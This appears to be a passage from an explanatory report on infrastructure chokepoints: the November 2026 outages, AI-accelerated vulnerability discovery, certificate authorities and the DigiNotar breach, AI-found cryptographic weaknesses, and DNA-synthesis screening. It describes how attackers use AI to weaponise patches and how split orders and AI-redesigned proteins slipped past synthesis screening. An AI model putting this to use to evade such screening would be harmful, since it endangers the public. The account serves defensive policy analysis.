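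An offline backup is a copy of important data with no connection to the network, so nothing on the network can damage it. Maersk's server in Ghana served as an offline backup by accident. An owner who restores from a backup loses whatever has changed since the last copy, up to a day's work if staff make one each night. The owner also has to practise restoring, and practice can go wrong. On 13 November 2026, Workday, which runs personnel systems for about 11,500 organisations, was testing its disaster-recovery site when the site unexpectedly connected to live databases. The company shut customers out while it checked the data, according to the Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

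The biggest drawback of staging updates is that security patches take longer to reach everyone. A month's delay matters little for a new feature, but delaying a patch leaves a known hole open, and attackers can study the patch for clues to where the hole is.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Much of Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November 2026, even though Microsoft had staged releases, rollback tools and a partitioned network. The fault was in gateway servers, which connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. In July, engineers had installed a fix with a hidden defect on these servers. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that they released it in stages over several weeks and saw no problems. It then ran worldwide for more than three months. Load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used older machines with fewer processor cores, where it was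 less severe.

A combination of conditions exposed the fault. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateways that handle email. About 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, which Microsoft first attributed to an unrelated issue and later, in its *Post Incident Report* (2026), to planned maintenance. When North American traffic peaked, servers began to freeze. The network moved their traffic to the remaining servers, which then froze too.

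At the worst point of Microsoft's global outage, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Partitions should have kept the cascade local, but a separate fault stopped them from working. Moving Teams traffic to a backup gateway was itself a safety measure.

Rollback failed too, because the normal tools could not quickly reverse a change from months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as engineers brought them back, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and return it to service. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November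 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

The interruption was long, but Microsoft found no permanently lost business email. Business Standard reports that staff in British hospitals and GP surgeries lost access to email and other systems they use to share patient information.

Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateways' capacity, and change where Teams traffic goes when something fails, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Smaller zones should contain a cascade better, but each will need more spare capacity because it can draw less on the others.

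### Were the November outages connected?

The Microsoft outage was followed by the nationwide ground stop on 13 November, delays at JPMorgan Chase and other banks on 16 November, and failures at Apple, Marriott and the NSA on 17 November. Many people suspected a coordinated attack. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) says the administration saw no sign of one. Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no reason to believe any of the incidents were related.

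T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in so short a time were statistically improbable and pointed to a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent was very unlikely but could not rule it out. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, as saying that nobody had fully explained anything.

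Whether the cluster was improbable depends on how common outages are. Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 18 November that his team had compared that period's network outages with the previous 52 weeks and found they "were up a little bit", but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). With outages this frequent, it isn't very surprising for a few well-known organisations to have them in the same week, and reporters were looking for more after the first two. But the comparison counts outages and does not measure their size, and Karas agreed that the Microsoft failure and the ground stop were big events.

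The available details also point to separate causes. Microsoft's defect dated from July. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The ground stop began while a contractor was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that the same technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. The FAA had introduced safeguards for such changes after a similar router failure in 2009, but its head told Congress that they did not seem to have worked.

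Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outages more broadly to institutions rushing to patch newly discovered flaws. Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed and blamed AI for the rush. If they are right, the rush could have contributed to the outages even if they had no technical cause in common.

The evidence that a rush to patch caused the outages is good in only one case. According to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Clayton said some NSA systems did not come back up after the agency patched PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft has not said what its July fix was for. Neither the aviation work nor Workday's test was a security patch. So the rush to patch probably caused some outages that month, but it does not explain the two largest.

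### How AI speeds up finding flaws

In October 2026, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Hot Air's *WSJ* (2026). The article attributes the increase to AI, including Mythos, a model good at finding software bugs that Anthropic released in April, and later models from OpenAI.

Some of the flaws are in software that a huge number of organisations use. AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP in October, and in November a start-up called Calif used AI to help find one in Java, a language that many large companies use in their systems. Oracle, which owns Java, issued a patch, and CISA urged organisations to install it.

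AI can also find attacks that the people testing with it cannot explain. Karas said that an AI system had broken into a web application for his team and could run its own commands there. Three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how it had done so. Defenders have to understand a flaw before they can patch it, so after a result like this they would know that the application was vulnerable but not how to fix it.

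Attackers have similar tools. According to the Los Angeles Times, the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using ARTEX, an AI system that automates break-ins, since at least August. Three days later, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers were using AI to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack that exploits it, without human involvement. India's computer emergency team described a campaign in which AI tools cut the time between first access and damage from days to a few hours.

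Staged release becomes riskier if AI helps attackers exploit patches faster. Suppose a hypothetical company releases a patch evenly over ten days, and attackers need five days to turn it into an attack. Half the machines are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts the five days to one, 90% are exposed. To get back to half, the company would have to finish the release in two days, which leaves far less time to notice a fault like CrowdStrike's. Rollback and separated networks then become more important, because they limit the damage from a bad patch without slowing the release of a good one.

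Destructive attacks have not so far increased as more software flaws have been found. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (2026) notes that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks have fallen in recent months. When defenders find and patch a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it, and AI could eventually leave widely used software with far fewer flaws. But Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not yet as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

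Whether defenders benefit also depends on who installs the patches. Large companies have the staff to do it within days, while many small organisations and public agencies don't. Operators of power grids, railways and hospitals have to keep their systems running continuously and get few chances to test a change, according to *SoK*, a review of AI and infrastructure security (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). A railway cannot shut down every time a supplier finds a flaw, so its machines may stay open to attack long after an office has patched the same software.

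## Encryption and digital certificates

Public-key cryptography is used to sign software updates and to protect online banking, private messages and nearly every web page. Browsers worldwide rely on a few dozen organisations to confirm that websites are genuine. Those organisations all use the same few mathematical methods, so a flaw in one method could affect most of them at once.

### Public keys and signatures

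Older encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the sender and receiver have to share the key beforehand. In public-key encryption, the receiver has two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. A customer can therefore send a secret to a bank without first agreeing on a key.

RSA, one of the most common methods, makes both keys from two prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key consists of their product, 33, and the number 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The private key is 7. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

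The 7 is chosen so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20, so anyone who can split 33 into the primes 3 and 11 can work out the private key. In RSA-2048 the product has 617 digits, and nobody has published a way for today's computers to split it fast enough to be useful.

To sign the number 4, the owner of the private key raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which shows that the signer had the private key. Real systems sign a short digest calculated from the whole file, so changing a single letter makes the signature invalid.

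Web browsers use public-key methods mainly at the start of a connection, to check who is at the other end and to agree on a temporary shared key (key establishment). A faster cipher, usually AES, then encrypts the traffic with that key.

### How a browser decides to trust a site

Encryption is of little use if the public key belongs to an impostor. A website's owner therefore gets a certificate, a file that links a public key to the site's web address. A certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the address.

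Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the site's certificate names the right address and has not expired. It then checks that a chain of signatures leads back to an authority on the list, and that the site has the matching private key. If a check fails, the browser shows a warning.

Nearly any certificate authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any address. A bank may choose its own authority carefully, but an impostor with a certificate from a different, careless authority could pass the same checks. Each authority is therefore a single point of control for most of the web. Although adding a second supplier usually makes a system safer, adding an authority gives attackers another target.

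### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority with about 50 employees. According to the official investigation by the security company Fox-IT, an intruder entered its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) found that the intruder had taken over all eight of the servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall allowed many exceptions to this separation. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reported that the certificate servers stood in a highly secured room, but one weak password gave access to all of them over the network.

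Staff found 128 false certificates in a routine check on 19 July and cancelled them, then found and cancelled another 204 over the next eight days. They thought they had contained the break-in. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

They had missed a certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com. From 4 to 29 August, someone used it to impersonate Google, which could have exposed people's emails and passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several people can share an address and some older browsers left no record. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, including some that named Skype, Facebook, Twitter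 and the CIA, but could not be sure they had found them all.

Browsers can check with an authority whether a certificate has been cancelled, but DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number missing from its records, including that of the false Google certificate. On 1 September engineers changed the response for unknown numbers to "revoked", which blocked any false certificates they had not yet found, at least in browsers that made the check.

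The attack came to light because Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran, who posted about it on a forum. Chrome could detect the attack without relying on DigiNotar because Google had built into the browser a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

### Withdrawing trust

The intruder had tampered with the logs and could have made other certificates that looked just like genuine ones. Cancelling the known false certificates was therefore not enough, because no DigiNotar certificate was reliable any more. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google removed the company from their lists of trusted authorities, as SecurityWeek reported. Updated browsers then rejected all its certificates, including the genuine ones. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

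The Dutch government also depended on DigiNotar, including for DigiD, the login that residents use for tax returns and other public services. Investigators had no proof that the intruder had made false government certificates, but they could not rule it out. On 3 September the government began running DigiNotar's systems itself, and the interior minister said the government could not guarantee the security of its own websites. Agencies had to replace their certificates quickly. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request, which kept services running but meant that Dutch users' computers accepted DigiNotar certificates for longer.

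Removing a large authority would be much harder, because it could cut off a sizeable part of the web. Browser makers can instead reject only new certificates and let old ones expire, as Mozilla did in 2016 with another authority, StartCom. This gives customers time to switch authorities, but it would not have helped with DigiNotar, whose existing certificates were the problem.

### Public certificate logs

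After the DigiNotar breach, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes it hard to issue a certificate secretly. Chrome has required it for new certificates since 2018, and Apple adopted a similar rule that year.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends it to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate, and browsers reject a certificate without them. Each log's software combines the digests of all its entries into one. If an operator later deletes or changes an entry, the combined digest no longer matches, so outsiders can detect the change.

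If such logs had been in use in 2011, browsers would have rejected the attackers' false Google certificate unless it was logged, and Google could have seen a logged one by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the large-scale spying began. However, the logs cannot stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and even a day's delay in detecting one may be long enough to attack one person. The logs also help only if organisations check them, and a small organisation may not.

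The logs rely on digital signatures too. Someone who could forge signatures could forge both the certificate and the promises attached to it.

### The findings of December 2026

Most certificates use either RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on different mathematical problems. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break both. Nobody has built one that large yet. Researchers could also find a better way to attack them using ordinary computers.

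On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

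Three US agencies had said in a joint statement on 2 December that the companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new algorithms, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The two messages are compatible. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, said the joint statement was about present danger, while the NSA was also concerned about data that adversaries are collecting now to read later.

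Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. If an attack would need one, nobody can carry it out yet; otherwise, the only remaining barrier may be its cost, which tends to fall.

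Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AI had not broken RSA-2048, despite rumours that it had. The NSA's guidance is consistent with this. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to the new algorithms, which the agency would probably not suggest if it thought RSA as a whole had failed.

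In September an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The usual formula for the best published factoring method implies that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work. The same chips would need about a billion years, so faster hardware alone is not a near-term threat to RSA-2048, but a better factoring method could be.

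### Moving to new algorithms

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. The main ones are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic say the December findings do not affect them.

Both standards are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, so the move could replace one shared weakness with another. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind them, which it says is unrelated to the December findings. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a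 signature method that does not use lattices.

Cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), sees an advantage in AI getting good at codebreaking now, while organisations are still choosing and installing replacement cryptography. Anthropic's models had already found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The weakness did not affect any production system.

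The main deadlines are now as follows.

| Who | What has to change | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (own plan) | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Key establishment in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal contractors (planned rule) | Systems covered by NIST standards | End of 2030 |
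| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | End of 2031 |
| UK organisations (NCSC timetable) | Highest-priority systems | Start of 2031 |
| UK organisations (NCSC timetable) | All systems | 2035 |

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order signed in June 2026, sets the dates for federal agencies and contractors. The rule for new national security purchases predates the order, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* explains.

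Browser makers and large internet companies can easily add new key establishment methods through ordinary updates, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. Replacing signatures takes longer because certificate authorities need new keys that browsers and other devices trust, and must then reissue certificates. Software makers also have to sign their programs again. The new signatures can be too large for small devices or old network protocols. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420.

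US agencies warned in 2023 that many organisations do not know everywhere they use public-key cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Pushing Agencies for ‘Quantum-Readiness’ Roadmap*. The cryptography may be inside a door lock, a factory controller or a supplier's software. Some devices check updates against a key built permanently into a chip, so the owner may have to replace the hardware to switch to post-quantum algorithms. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants operators to deal with such equipment first. Old and new systems also have to work together during the switch, but leaving the old algorithms enabled may let an attacker force a connection to use them.

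### Recorded traffic

Changing algorithms protects future messages but not old ones that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to decrypt it later. A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca describes when this is a problem:

s + m > b

where s is how many years the data must stay secret, m is how many years the move to new algorithms will take, and b is how many years remain until someone can break the old ones. Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for 30 years, the clinic takes four years to switch, and a break comes in 15. Whoever recorded its traffic could read the last records sent under the old system 19 years too early.

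Modern browsers use a new temporary key for each connection, so a thief who later steals a website's private key cannot read recordings of earlier connections. This does not help if an attacker can break the mathematics used to establish keys, because each recording contains what the attacker needs to work out the temporary key.

Forging a signature to impersonate a website, by contrast, works only while browsers still accept the old algorithm. This is a good reason for the US order to set an earlier deadline for key establishment than for signatures.

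### What would make a break catastrophic

Reading old messages could cause great harm, but forging signatures could cause more damage faster because it would let attackers give instructions to machines. The M.E.Doc hackers had to break into a company to send its customers a malicious update. Attackers who could forge signatures could pose as almost any software maker without a break-in, though they would still need a way to deliver the update.

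The worst case would be a fast way to break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography on ordinary computers, if attackers got it before most systems had switched to other algorithms. Removing one certificate authority from browsers would not help, because the others would have the same weakness. Software makers would struggle to distribute fixes, because a machine that relies on the old signatures could not tell a genuine update from a forged one. Technicians might have to update many machines by hand, as they did after the CrowdStrike failure, but on a far larger scale.

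A method that needed a lot of computing time to break each key would do less damage, but an attacker would still benefit because so many machines rely on a few keys. If breaking one key took a month, an attacker could break only 12 a year, but one of those could belong to a major certificate authority or to a company that updates hundreds of millions of machines. Moving those few keys, and the devices that check them, to post-quantum signatures early would remove the most valuable targets.

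Another defence is to combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. For illustration, if each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommends such hybrids. The NCSC advised organisations in 2023 to use hybrid key establishment only as a step towards purely post-quantum systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Agency Publishes Post-Quantum Guidance For Firms*. Hybrids add complexity, but the lattice results strengthen the case for keeping them longer.

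Systems that can change algorithms quickly would recover sooner if one is broken. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring equipment that cannot change, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Keeping the December findings secret also gives defenders time, but thieves could steal them from the companies, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out. Other researchers could make similar discoveries, since two companies have already found weaknesses separately.

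## Suppliers of synthetic DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA are one of the few places where anyone could stop a person from releasing a pathogen that spreads by itself. They differ from an update service or a certificate authority because they don't send instructions to anyone, and a catastrophe would begin with the pathogen's release rather than with them.

DNA carries genetic information in the sequence of its chemical units, called nucleotides, which come in four types. A researcher who needs a particular sequence sends it to a supplier, which makes and ships the molecule. Some companies sell only short pieces, called oligonucleotides or oligos. Fewer can make accurate pieces as long as a gene. These typically cost $70 to $210 per order, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Other companies make benchtop synthesisers,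 machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, cancer treatments and diagnostic tests.

In 2002, researchers in New York State built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a natural sample. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that the price per nucleotide has since fallen more than a thousandfold and that the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

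### How one release could grow

Like a computer worm, a virus that passes between people can keep spreading without further action from whoever released it. In a hypothetical example, if each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round, after 100 days. Growth slows as people become immune or avoid each other, and many real outbreaks die out early by chance. But once an outbreak is growing, arresting the person who started it does not stop it.

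*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) argues that governments should start with viruses when they tighten the rules, partly because a toxin such as ricin harms only the people exposed to it.

The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than 20 million people, directly and indirectly. Vaccination can stop a pandemic from growing once enough people are immune, but developing, making and delivering a vaccine takes time. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage against COVID-19, even though the vaccine rollout was the fastest in history.

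Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and experts disagree about how hard it would be. Esvelt told a US Senate committee that thousands of skilled people could now create infectious viruses this way (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). Sceptics reply that laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that people can't get from written instructions.

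AI may be changing this. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Access to mid-2025 language models did not substantially help them complete all the tasks needed to make a virus, though the group with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do today.

### How concentrated the market is

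IFP counted roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA in June 2026, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* (September 2026) puts China's share of DNA suppliers at about 34%. These are shares of companies, not of sales. In January 2026, Edison and colleagues cited an estimate that Chinese suppliers account for 40% of the global market.

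The industry is much larger if it includes companies that sell only short pieces of DNA. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report more than 700 known suppliers, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening.

The market is concentrated by country more than by company. No single supplier is a chokepoint, because customers can go to another. The industry is a chokepoint only if hundreds of companies check their orders, which is hard to achieve without a law.

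The case for trying is that a DNA order shows both who is buying and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes gives almost no indication of the buyer's plans. IFP says that its authors and their partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

### How screening works

A supplier first verifies the customer's identity, institution and delivery address, and checks the customer's name against government sanctions lists.

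Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA and the protein the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Suppliers therefore check the order as well as the customer, whereas a launch code verifies only the person using it.

If the software finds a match, a human expert reviews it. Many matches are innocent, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of a dangerous virus. The reviewer may ask the customer what the DNA is for and contact the biosafety officer at their institution.

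Finally, the supplier ships the order or refuses it. US guidance advises a supplier that still has concerns to contact the FBI. Suppliers that follow the main industry protocol keep records for eight years, which can help investigators trace a suspicious order.

False alarms are a major drawback of screening. In a hypothetical year with a million orders, ten of them malicious, software that flags all ten along with 1% of the rest would leave reviewers about 10,000 orders to check. Reviewers may become careless, and customers whose research is delayed may switch to a supplier that screens less strictly.

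IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. The AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate.

### Standards and tools

Suppliers argued about these costs from the start. In 2009 two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a fixed list, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months after criticism, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

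That November, both companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol requires an expert to review each match. Members share a database of regulated pathogens and a form for reporting suspicious orders. The consortium had 40 members in 10 countries in 2025 (Diggans, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, 2025). Even if all of them sell gene-length DNA, they are only about a fifth of the suppliers IFP counted, though some non-members also screen.

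Suppliers can screen orders with SecureDNA, free software that began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It encrypts both the customer's order and the database of dangerous sequences before comparing them, which protects the customer's trade secrets and keeps anyone from using the database as a guide. The software looks for short stretches of DNA from controlled organisms, along with variants likely to work the same way. To reduce false alarms, it ignores any stretch that also occurs in harmless organisms.

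The Common Mechanism, a sequence-screening tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva, is free and open-source. Several companies sell other screening tools. IFP concludes that suppliers can no longer credibly call sequence screening too expensive, and that the main expense is checking customers.

Deciding which sequences are dangerous is a harder problem. As of June 2026, no government had issued a standard detailed enough for software to apply directly, so suppliers used different databases. A voluntary group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk in the hope that regulators will adopt its work. An IGSC working group has built a prototype set of test sequences, described in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, so developers can compare the accuracy of their tools.

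### The test of 38 suppliers

Edison, Toner and Esvelt, all at MIT, tested whether voluntary screening would stop a suspicious customer. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments.

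Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it did so because the researchers had also ordered fragments related to ricin. It shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

The team released its results in 2024 and published a fuller account in January 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* quotes the team as saying the results describe screening as it was in October 2023.

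Several IGSC members replied that their software had recognised the sequences. They had shipped the fragments because each was legal and harmless by itself, and they could not see what the customer had ordered from other companies. They also said that if they demanded proof of authorisation for legal products, they would lose customers to less careful competitors.

Edison and colleagues acknowledge that, for most suppliers, they could not tell whether the software missed the sequences or the company noticed them and shipped anyway. The figure of 36 out of 38 is therefore a poor measure of the software's accuracy, but a good measure of whether the whole system, including the law and the companies' incentives, would have stopped this customer.

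In a second round, the researchers ordered more easily recognised influenza fragments from eight US companies outside the IGSC, weeks after law enforcement was due to have discussed the first results with the suppliers. All eight shipped the fragments without asking for authorisation or verifying the buyer's identity.

IFP says that experts hotly debated the MIT team's methods, but that several unpublished studies done with industry and government support the team's general conclusion. The researchers kept those studies private partly to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak, so outsiders cannot check them.

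The danger from this virus is also uncertain. It would probably not cause a pandemic today, because related modern strains have given people some immunity. But Edison and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of a pandemic would mean several million deaths on average.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in Science that the screening software could not reliably detect AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. They used openly available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools.

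The researchers worked with the tools' developers on a fix before publishing. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work. The fix was quick because suppliers used only a few tools, so improving each one protected many companies at once. This reliance on a few tools also means that a flaw in one can leave many suppliers exposed.

The whole test took place on computers, so it does not show that the missed variants were dangerous. IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when researchers made them. For now, IFP considers suppliers that don't screen a more urgent problem than AI-designed evasion.

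A whole virus also seems harder to redesign than a single protein. Edison and colleagues note that when AI models designed working viruses that infect bacteria, those viruses were at least 93% similar to natural ones. Screening by similarity may therefore remain useful for longer against agents that can spread. For proteins, *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes software that predicts what a sequence would do even if it resembles nothing in the database. It proposes starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

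### The law in late 2026

No US federal law requires every supplier to screen orders, and the government's guidance on screening, first issued in 2010, is voluntary. Making smallpox virus without authorisation is a crime, however, and anyone who possesses certain dangerous viruses, or complete DNA for making some of them, needs government approval. Export controls also cover some shipments abroad.

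In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, but suppliers only had to declare that they complied. President Donald Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that the new rules require scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST will also run surprise tests like the MIT team's. A researcher who violates the rules can lose federal funding for up to five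 years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The rules do not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimates that the government funds about 75% of US life sciences research. That figure does not show how much of the risk the rules cover, because someone planning an attack has little need for a federal grant. The policy affects such a person mainly if suppliers decide to screen all customers the same way.

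Some suppliers will probably improve their screening because of US funding rules. A German company told IFP that it had adopted a better screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) likewise suggests that US purchasing rules could spread screening abroad. A company that sells only to private customers has no such incentive.

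Drew Endy of Stanford University says NIST has a great deal to do quickly under the policy and may not get the funds, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). A future president could also change the policy without Congress.

Two bipartisan bills could close the gap, but neither has become law. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier that sells in the United States.

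Many suppliers want a law that requires screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), the head of a DNA synthesis company argues that firms that skip screening can win the orders that careful firms delay or refuse. Scientists and AI developers, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory screening in the June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

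Britain's screening guidance, published in 2024, is voluntary. In August 2026, ministers were considering making screening compulsory, either through new biological weapons legislation or by amending existing law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. An analysis cited by IFP found that mandatory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits come from pandemics that screening would prevent, so they depend on a guess about how likely such pandemics are.

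The European Union has no general screening requirement in force, but its proposed Biotech Act, which mostly loosens regulation, would add one. France already controls longer pieces of DNA from listed pathogens and toxins, with criminal penalties. After France publicised the rule in 2024, Edison and colleagues saw screening tools spread among suppliers with French customers, including companies that had earlier turned down free tools. That suggests the main obstacle had been a lack of incentive, not the price of software.

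### Ways around the suppliers

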